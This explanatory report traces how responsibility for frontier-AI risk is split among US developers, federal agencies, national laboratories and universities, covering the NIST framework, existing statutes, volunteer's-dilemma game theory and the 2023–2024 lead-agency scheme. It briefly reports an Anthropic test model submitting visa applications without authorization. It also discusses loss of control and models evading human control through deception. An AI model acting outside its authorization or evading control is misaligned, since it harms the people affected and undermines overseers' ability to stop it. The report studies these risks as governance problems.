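# Who is responsible for managing AI risk across government, academia and the national laboratories

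## What it means to be responsible for AI risk

Managing the risks of advanced AI means finding out what the most capable systems can do, judging what harm they might cause, and acting on that judgment before and after people start to use them. Several US institutions are each responsible for part of this work, but none for all of it.

Developers are the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They know their own models best and decide when to release them. Federal agencies write rules, bring cases and protect secrets, each within limits set by Congress or the President. No agency's mission covers AI risk as a whole, so each approaches it from its own area, such as cybersecurity, trade or weapons.

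The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, three of which work on nuclear weapons. Many of the laboratories' scientists are cleared to handle weapons data, so they can run tests that nobody could run in the open. Universities train many of the field's researchers and publish methods and findings that anyone can check. University scholars can criticize a developer as outsiders, but they usually see less of its models than its staff do.

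A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Its generality makes it useful but also makes its hazards hard to assign to one office. Three hazards take up much of the policy debate. In a cyberattack, a model can find previously unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with minimal human input, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page guide to an executive order of the same name. With biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the fear is that a model could supply expertise that would-be attackers lack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest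 survey of the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A further category, systemic risks, includes effects on the labor market and human autonomy.

### Authority, capability and accountability

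People who ask who is responsible for AI risk may be asking who has authority, capability or accountability. Authority is the legal power to require or forbid something. Capability is having enough skilled people, access to the model, computing power and the right data. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result to someone who can penalize failure. A body is fully responsible for a task if it is a named institution with all three.

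The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of capability without authority or accountability. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and its experts had full discretion over the content, as Bengio and colleagues note. But the experts' task was to synthesize evidence. They cannot order a company to run a test or hold back a model, and nobody will call them to account if a model they wrote about does serious damage. Their capability is also limited. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a passage from the report explaining that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or arms treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified.

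President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in October 2026. ("Super Intelligence" has been the executive branch's official term for AI since September 29.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Having a named leader and a short reporting line makes it more accountable than most federal work on AI has been.

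Its authority is much more limited. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days at its first official meeting, on October 15, and that members did not discuss any new laws or rules. They agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, a Hindustan Times article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the charter directs the task force to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response within existing authorities, and that officials expect it to yield to industry as the primary vehicle for managing risks. The task force is a temporary coordinator, but when the 120 days run out around mid-February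 2027, the White House can extend its work or hand it to an agency, which could lead to something more permanent.

If industry is to be the primary manager of the risks, developers should pass all three tests. They plainly have the capability. They also have an owner's ordinary authority over what they make, which for now covers most decisions about a model. Accountability is the weak point. The administration's answer is an accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 and that Trump has called "morally binding". The White House met the signatories on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by January 31, 2027 the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review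 their compliance. These are real steps, with dates that outsiders can check. But the company employs the team and pays the auditor, and the committee belongs to its own board. The published milestones also don't specify what happens to a company that misses one.

Scholars disagree about how much to rely on AI developers to manage the risks of their own work. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites earlier work on corporate self-regulation by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argued that firms lack independence and thought this weakness especially serious for monitoring. It also cites Kenneth Bamberger's finding that the routines that make a firm efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants it to notice. Other researchers cited in the essay see risk management by the companies themselves as the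 only realistic strategy, because the private sector has so much more of the expertise and money. One can accept both views, because the objections to relying on developers are mostly about accountability, not capability. A developer may be the only body able to do a given test but a poor choice to judge whether it did the test honestly.

### Five tasks

Responsibility for AI risk is easier to trace when the work is divided up. The working division used here has five parts: knowing what is being built, assessing it, deciding on its release, responding to incidents, and answering for the result. It does not come from any statute or official framework.

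Managing AI risk starts with knowing what is being built, because nobody can test a model they don't know about. This includes knowing which models are in training, what their developers expect them to be able to do, and whether staff already use them inside the company. A developer learns this in the course of its business, while everyone else depends on disclosure, formal reporting or intelligence work.

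Assessing a model means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It also means interpreting the scores, which requires different expertise for different hazards. For example, if a model does very well on virology questions, people who know how biological weapons fail need to judge whether that ability brings a working weapon any closer.

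Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model, with or without restrictions, and in the United States that is normally the developer. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2026) guide with the same title as the June 2026 executive order, interprets federal leverage under the order as resting on "incentives and partnership rather than compulsion". As of December 1, the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, was asking Congress for mandatory incident reporting and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This request suggests that the government does not already have and use those powers.

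An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorization. In the first case before the Super Intelligence Force, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications without authorization. Responding to an incident means learning of it, stopping it, warning anyone else who is exposed and finding the cause, and different people may be responsible for these steps. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bracewell, the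 department's task force has declared that its targets are foreign state actors, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Prosecutors can punish someone who misuses a model, but they are much less help when a model does something its developer never intended and no one has committed a crime.

Answering for the result differs from the other four tasks because it applies to each of them. Someone must be able to ask why nobody knew about a model, why a test missed a danger, why a release went ahead or why a warning came late, and the body that did the work must be required to answer. Without that requirement, an institution may do a task well for years voluntarily, then drop it when its budget or priorities change.

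Responsibility for even a single hazard is split among several offices. The June order, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), deals largely with cybersecurity. Under the order, the White House budget office consults the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on whether grant money is available for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The government's personnel office widens the hiring of security specialists, and the Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting AI-enabled intrusions. The President's science adviser has a say in a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Council has traditionally been a hub for this sort of cross-cutting work, but the order assigns it no role, as horizonlaunchpad points out in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*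 Each assignment makes sense for the office that received it, but no official is accountable for all of them together.

### The NIST framework, and what it leaves open

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the best-known official division of the work of managing AI risk. NIST is the standards institute in the Commerce Department and also houses the federal AI testing center. The framework's executive summary describes it as a voluntary guide for organizations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

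NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's four functions into categories and subcategories. *Govern* covers the organization's policies, risk tolerance and roles. *Map* establishes a system's context, which includes its purpose, its users, the people it could affect and its third-party components. *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, using quantitative or qualitative methods. *Manage* means acting on what the organization has learned, which can include changing the system or withdrawing it. Govern applies throughout the other three functions. Most users would start with map once govern is in place, but NIST does not present the actions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

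The five tasks line up with these functions only roughly.

| Task | Closest part of the NIST framework |
|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | Map; also Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of the organization's AI systems |
| Assessing it | Measure; under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system |
| Deciding on its release | No single function: map informs a first go/no-go decision, measure adds evidence, manage acts on it |
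| Responding to incidents | Manage; also Govern 4.3, on identifying incidents and sharing information |
| Answering for the result | Govern 2, on accountability structures within the organization |

The match is limited because the NIST framework is written for individual organizations. A company's inventory under Govern 1.6 lists the systems that the company runs, but does not show the government which models are being trained across the country. Under Govern 2.3, "executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility" for decisions about AI risk. The framework does not make anyone responsible for any of its functions nationally, and NIST did not intend it to. NIST's job under a 2020 law was to offer organizations a resource. NIST is now revising the framework. The changes that the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity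 and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects who is responsible nationally.

Other guidance also places responsibility inside the organization. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology condensed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258. A follow-up guide, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), matches practical steps to the functional teams within an organization that would most likely carry them out. This is probably the right approach for a hospital or bank adopting AI, but it does not help much with a frontier model whose failure could hurt people who never dealt with the company that built it.

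Part of the difficulty, as NIST explains in its account of the map function, is that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts, so good intentions at one stage can be undermined at another. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay extends the point with the example of Hurricane Katrina. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the deaths of nearly 1,400 people also had to do with depleted public services and other failing infrastructure, which a better levee does not fix. Something similar could happen with two AI developers that both follow the framework carefully. An attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw in a water utility's software and the other's to write the code that exploits it. Each company could review its own records and find nothing alarming.

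## Why the job fell between institutions

In the water-utility example, each company followed its own rules, and the attack succeeded because nobody was responsible for both. Agencies, national laboratories and universities leave similar gaps, and negligence explains little of this. Developers have the models and most of the expertise, while the government keeps much weapons knowledge secret. Congress has assigned powers by sector and by hazard, and universities cannot require access to a model or block its release.

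### Who has the models and who has the secrets

Outsiders mostly learn about a new model from its developer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the resulting problem of "unknown unknowns", in which a model may be dangerous while the regulator has no meaningful access to it or knowledge of it. Without that access or knowledge, the regulator does not know what to ask the developer for.

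Federal agencies have also been slow to assess the AI industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has long had the power to survey industries that matter to national defense. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reported that the bureau had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, argues that traditional regulators often lack the technical expertise to evaluate advanced systems, and that they need new ways to coordinate because the harms span their areas of responsibility. More money could fix the shortage of expertise, but hiring experts would not solve the coordination problem.

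With nuclear weapons, the people who could recognize a dangerous answer from an AI model work under secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act bars the disclosure of Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. An engineer at an AI developer may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about warhead design is correct, and a weapons scientist who can tell might not be free to explain why. LawAI adds that an advanced model might produce Restricted Data by inferring it from public sources, even if nobody designed it to. A university team that looked for such answers could end up with material it cannot legally publish.

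In biology, by contrast, the main US laws restrict dangerous organisms and hostile purposes, while much of the underlying science is in open journals, so anyone can test a model's knowledge of it. Secrecy makes it harder to judge later whether that knowledge would help a real attacker.

### What existing statutes cover

Bullock and colleagues asked whether the government could use existing laws to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. Their short answer was "no", because a complete system would need new legislation. Existing powers might be enough for parts of such a system, however, and they reviewed eleven groups of these powers in descending order of likely usefulness. The table lists those that bear most directly on a dangerous model.

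| Law | What the government can do with it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collect information from companies by regulation or subpoena; put defense contracts first in the queue; allocate scarce goods | Agencies have mostly collected information through one-time industry surveys, and none has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a license to export chips, non-public software or data | Generally do not reach published software |
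| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings with foreign parties in a declared emergency | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and "information" is exempt |
| Procurement law | Attach safety conditions to federal contracts | A company can turn down the contract |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; demand confidential business information for industry studies | It is a consumer protection law, and an awkward fit for weapons risks |
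| Atomic Energy Act | Control access to Restricted Data; ask a court to stop a disclosure | Nuclear weapons only, with free speech challenges likely |
| Biological and chemical weapons acts | Prosecute, or sue to stop, knowing assistance with such weapons | No precedent for a suit against the maker of a dual-use technology |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Regulate who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins | Courts would probably reject a licensing system for models built on this law alone |

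The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes first on LawAI's list partly because President Biden had already used it. His 2023 order on AI used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on training runs, security measures and safety test results. Critics objected that the law was about production, not restriction. LawAI found the objection legally dubious but conceded that an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime was unusual, since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had last renewed the Act in 2019, through September 2025.

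Export controls are quicker to use. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement at once, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 over chips bound for China and Russia. But the exemption for published software may cover a developer that posts a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download. If BIS tried to ban the posting, it would have to defend the ban against a First Amendment claim, and courts struck down comparable limits on encryption software in the 1990s. LawAI thinks the government's argument may be stronger for weights than for source code, because no human can read weights.

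None of the eleven groups of powers specifically addresses loss of control. The weapons statutes require someone who knowingly helps. Export controls require an item and a recipient who is abroad or a foreign national. If a model acts against its operators' wishes on a server in Virginia, there may be no accomplice and no export. The Federal Trade Commission probably comes closest to covering this case, since it can sue over likely injuries to consumers, and careless development might count as an unfair practice if a court agreed. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, argued that frontier models needed their own guardrails in addition to sector rules, partly because they develop new capabilities unpredictably.

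Whether a hazard has a clear owner helps explain how much attention it gets. In its coverage of expert opinion on AI risk, TechTarget observes that security threats fit existing frameworks and are easier to assign to an owner, whereas concentration of power and effects on jobs rarely have one. Loss of control, unlike cyberattacks, had no existing agency to handle it.

Officials may not know what powers they have. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the think tank Center for American Progress and another group, Governing for Impact, surveys these powers. In Tech Policy Press' *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, the two groups wrote that earlier mapping efforts had left regulators "in the dark as key tools in their arsenal sit idle". This complaint comes from advocates rather than regulators. The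 groups were also more hopeful than LawAI, and argued that the government could do a great deal without Congress. The two positions are compatible, because an agency can pursue many harmful uses of AI under old laws and still have no general power to license a frontier model.

The executive branch can sometimes limit the release of AI models without a clear statute. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI, an advocacy group, calls this de facto licensing. Whatever its legal basis, such an intervention does not oblige any office to do the same for the next model.

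### Someone else's job

University scientists have no subpoena power. What they publish may embarrass a developer, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

People inside the industry can also feel far from the problem. Research by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, examines AI supply chains, in which one group supplies data, another builds the model and a third puts it into a product. Dividing software into modules lets people build large systems without anyone needing to understand every part, but it makes it harder for each group to answer questions about bias in the data upstream or misuse downstream. As a result, people stop seeing those questions as their responsibility.

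AI ethicists have applied the same point to the NIST framework. They imagine separate teams for model development, testing and cybersecurity, which may belong to one company or to three. When the finished system turns out to discriminate, the testers can truthfully reply that they did not build it, and the developers that their task was to deliver a working model. The framework's four functions do not correspond to the three teams, so a team can adopt the framework in good faith and still leave some of its functions unassigned. The ethicists propose a joint accountability agreement, a contract in which the teams settle in advance who owns each ethical duty, who monitors it and what happens after a breach. They concede that such contracts require more trust and openness than competitors may have.

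A contract might work between a developer and its testing firm, but it is harder to imagine one that binds a developer, a weapons laboratory, a university and four federal agencies, some of which may not tell the others what they know.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Even when several institutions can act and want the problem solved, each may wait for another. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal on a busy street. If another commuter phones the authorities, the driver's own call is wasted, but if everybody reasons this way, nobody calls. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and links it to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

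Suppose that n bodies each gain a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and that a body that acts gives up c, which is less than b. They all choose at the same time, without talking. A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that waits gets b if any other body acts and nothing otherwise. If each body waits with probability q, the chance that all n − 1 others wait is q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

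In the symmetric equilibrium, every body follows the same strategy and none could do better by changing its own. Acting and waiting must be worth the same, or every body would switch to the better option. Setting the two values equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), as Diekmann (1993) restates. The chance that all n bodies wait is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a quarter of the benefit (c/b = 0.25), the results are as follows.

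| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 21.4% |

A body on its own gets b − c if it acts and nothing if it doesn't, so it always acts. As more bodies are added, the chance that none of them acts rises toward a limit, which here is 25%. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the game to passers-by who might rescue an injured person, and there too the chance of a rescue levels off as the crowd grows. In equilibrium, acting and waiting are worth the same, so each body can expect only b − c, no more than it would get by always acting.

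The b in the formula is the gain to the body itself, which may be much smaller than the gain to the public. An agency whose mission barely touches a hazard has little to gain from dealing with it. At c/b = 0.8, the chance that neither of two bodies acts is 64%, and if c exceeds b, even a sole body does nothing. This low-gain case may describe loss of control better than the table does, since the problem there is less that many agencies are willing to act than that none has much reason to go first.

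*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reviews the research and reports that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that most experiments have not found that the job goes undone more often. An experiment by Bergstrom and his coauthors suggests a reason, which is that some people want to be the one who helps. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one member a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the member without one received $10 minus the same amount. Only the first volunteer paid. Someone who only wanted the problem solved would wait to see whether others paid, yet between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered as soon as they could. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters publicly named the donors. Agencies can also be eager to volunteer, especially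 when a new mission brings money and prestige.

The model is misleading in other ways when the players are institutions. Its players are identical, and any one of them can do the whole job. In practice, a developer has the AI model, a national laboratory has the scientists with security clearances, and an agency has the legal power, so a single volunteer may achieve very little. The model also has nobody who can order a player to act, whereas Congress or the President can order an agency to do so.

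Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate freely. The game also has one lopsided equilibrium for each player, in which that player acts and all the others wait, but players usually cannot reach one of these without coordination. Naming a lead agency is a way to choose one in advance.

### A suspected biological weapons risk

Suppose a university team has access to an unreleased model, and the team's biologists suspect that the model gives useful help toward making a biological weapon.

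The developer and the team know what is being built, and perhaps nobody else does. The June 2026 executive order may not change that, because its threshold is a classified level of cyber capability, and a model could be dangerous in biology without reaching it.

Assessing the model is harder because the team has only a suspicion. Few academics know enough about how such weapons fail to confirm it. Scientists at a national laboratory might, but they cannot test a model they have not received. The team also cannot simply try the steps in a lab, because the Select Agent Program regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens.

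The developer decides whether to release the model. In theory, the Justice Department could ask a court to block the release under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, by arguing that the developer would be knowingly assisting a weapons program. LawAI found no precedent for such a suit and doubted that courts would treat creating a dual-use model as knowing assistance. A written warning from the team might strengthen the government's case, so a cautious company lawyer could be reluctant to receive one. BIS could try an "is informed" letter, but this would raise the First Amendment problem already described if the developer plans to publish the weights. The Department of Health and Human Services knows the pathogens but lacks the technical expertise to oversee frontier models in general.

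The model has harmed no one and has done nothing outside its authorization, so there is no incident in the usual sense, and incident response may not begin. By the time an incident occurs, thousands of people may have the model.

It is unclear who answers for the result. If the team says nothing, it may have broken no duty. If it tells the developer, and the developer's own biologists disagree, the developer can say that it took the warning seriously. If the team calls an agency, the agency can truthfully say that the model is outside its mandate and pass the message on. The volunteer's dilemma applies most closely at the start, when the team decides whether to call anyone. The team could lose its access to the model by calling, and it may well assume that the developer's safety staff have already seen what it saw.

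### Whom experts hold responsible

Going by the largest recent survey on the question, the duty would fall mainly on two of the parties in this example, the developer and the government. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by MIT FutureTech with the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks but rated only those they knew about, so the number rating each risk varied from 34 to 163.

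Each of seven kinds of actor received two scores from 1 to 5 for each risk, one for how responsible it was for addressing the risk and one for how vulnerable it was to it. Developers of general-purpose models had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and "governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the same scores on most. The public and others affected by AI without necessarily using it scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all, as did AI users.

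Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicines have the same split between those who bear the risk and those who must prevent the harm. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to take care. The equivalents for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the full competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

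The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if organizations and governments carry on as they are. These numbers deserve caution because some of the experts had nominated themselves, and specialists often give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although at least one tournament used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths.

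The responsibility ratings don't depend on those probabilities, but they have their own limits. All governance actors share one category, so the survey cannot show whether the experts had in mind the Commerce Department, the Justice Department or a standards committee. In the biological weapons example, it supports the team's instinct to call the government but doesn't identify which agency to call. Universities have no category. The experts also gave a single score for a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score for developers may mean that they should fix the problem, that they can, or that they are causing it.

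### The case for overlap

Some tasks should have more than one body working on them. Saeri and colleagues note that when responsibility is spread over many actors, each can add a layer of protection, an approach engineers call defense in depth. Suppose three groups examine the suspect model and each has a one in five chance of missing the danger. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. A single group will miss it 20% of the time, with no other group to catch the error.

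Overlap has supporters in law as well. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) explores shared responsibilities as a way to handle cases where existing rules don't settle satisfactorily who must pay for harm from AI. If two parties are both liable, neither can escape liability by blaming the other.

The arithmetic depends on the groups' errors being unrelated. Three groups that all rely on the developer's own test results are closer to one group than to three independent ones. Saeri and colleagues have a similar worry on a larger scale, that developers and governments, the two actors the experts trust most, could fail together. The competition that discourages developers from taking precautions also tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. Shared responsibility can also become what the study calls an "accountability sink", in which many actors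 share a duty and none ends up responsible for it.

Overlap is therefore more useful for assessing a model than for acting on the result. Several groups can test the same model and disagree in public, and the disagreement is informative. But when a test finds something dangerous, one named body should have the duty to act, and the others should be free to complain if it does not. They may well need to, since between 17% and 42% of the subjects in the bonus experiment declined to help even when they knew that no one else could.

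## Dividing the risks among federal agencies, 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration made the first federal attempt to name a responsible body for each hazard. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about their largest models and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. A year later, a national security memorandum named a lead agency for most of the main hazards, to direct the federal work on each one with support from other agencies. President Trump has since withdrawn both documents.

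### What developers had to report

Biden's order centered on the "dual-use foundation model", a new official category for powerful general-purpose AI. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as a model with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition, presumably because users might find ways around them.

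The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or had shown an intent to. Each company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, a company had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for these risks apparently had nothing to report about them.

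The order set an interim threshold based on computing power, to apply until Commerce defined its own, because developers can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before its capabilities can be measured. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster of machines in a single data center that had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

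A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second would take 11.6 days at full speed to reach the main threshold of 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster could reach it in 17 minutes at full speed. A cluster one hundredth of the size, which its owner did not have to report, would need a little over a day. The cluster rule would therefore miss many of the machines that could train a biological model above the threshold, so the government depended on developers to report the models.

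Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with a better training method may get the same capability from less computing and so stay below the threshold. Still, the reporting duty was the strongest federal measure of its time for the first of the five tasks, knowing what is being built. It had little effect on release, since a company that had filed its reports could release a model without waiting for a reply.

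The order's assignments to agencies overlapped considerably. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to develop much the same weapons, and its report to the President had to include recommendations on regulating the models. The Defense Department had to commission a separate study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Homeland Security also had to set up an advisory board with experts from companies, universities and government.

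Biden left the independent regulatory agencies out of the order's definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to take part in some of the work on critical infrastructure. One of them is the Federal Trade Commission, the existing agency most likely to act on loss of control over AI.

### A lead agency for each hazard

The order also called for a national security memorandum to coordinate the executive branch's approach. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also known as NSM-25, set out that approach on October 24, 2024. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and much of it concerns the government's own use of AI. Section 3.3 covers models that companies build for users outside the government.

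That section gives a central role to the US AI Safety Institute, the testing unit at NIST. The unit became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, and "the Commerce center" here refers to the unit under all three names. The memorandum's deadlines are in days, which the table converts to dates.

| Hazard or role | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for developers | Commerce center | Every agency that runs or funds safety tests | Arrange voluntary testing before and after release; tell developers when an agency finds that a model could significantly harm public safety | Ongoing |
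| Cyber, biological and chemical risks: unclassified tests | Commerce center | Other relevant agencies, as appropriate | Test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperate; publish guidance on measuring these risks | April 22, 2025 |
| Cyber: classified tests | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Commerce center | Develop rapid tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | February 21, 2025 |
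| Nuclear and radiological: all tests | Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear weapons agency | Commerce center, NSA | Seek to develop rapid tests; evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it; report to the President every year | Tests: February 21, 2025. First evaluations: April 22. First report: July 21 |
| Biological and chemical: classified tests | No single lead: Energy, Homeland Security and the Commerce center jointly | Defense and other relevant agencies | Write a roadmap for future tests; Energy to start a pilot project with suitable facilities | Roadmap: May 22, 2025. Pilot: July 21 |

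Responsibility was clearest for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department led the secret and the open tests, and Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the Commerce center's work. The department was to build systems that could use Restricted Data and set up secure ways to bring in companies' models. It had to test the models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make them more capable. In an annual report, it had to summarize every evaluation, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the test methods were adequate. This would have eased the secrecy problem between developers and weapons scientists, because the scientists could examine the model themselves and give the result to people cleared to see it.

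For biology, the memorandum mostly called for further planning. The three agencies that shared responsibility for the roadmap had to decide which classified tests were worth doing and how to keep them from being mistaken for offensive weapons work. Homeland Security would help interpret the results. The Department of Health and Human Services had no named role in the roadmap or the pilot project, but it did have one in related work on using AI and supercomputers to improve biosecurity.

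The Commerce center connected these efforts. Any agency that ran or funded a safety test had 30 days to share the results with the center, subject to secrecy rules. In its summary of the memorandum, archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House called the center the industry's "primary port of contact" in the government.

This scheme would have helped the university team that suspected a model of helping with biological weapons. If a federal agency had funded the team's tests, that agency would have had to pass the results to the Commerce center, which had a channel to the developer. The team would still have had difficulty confirming its suspicion. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) had announced earlier that year that the two departments would develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, but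 the roadmap for such tests was not due until May 2025.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. The earliest deadline in the table was day 120, so all the deadlines came due under the Trump administration.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Dividing the hazards among agencies made it more important for their testers to work together. On November 20, 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum's government-wide approach.

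The first members came from four departments:

- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The ten laboratories included all three that work on nuclear weapons (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), according to the list in the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The center also brought in the National Institutes of Health, which filled part of the gap in biological expertise that the memorandum had left. No university or developer was a member.

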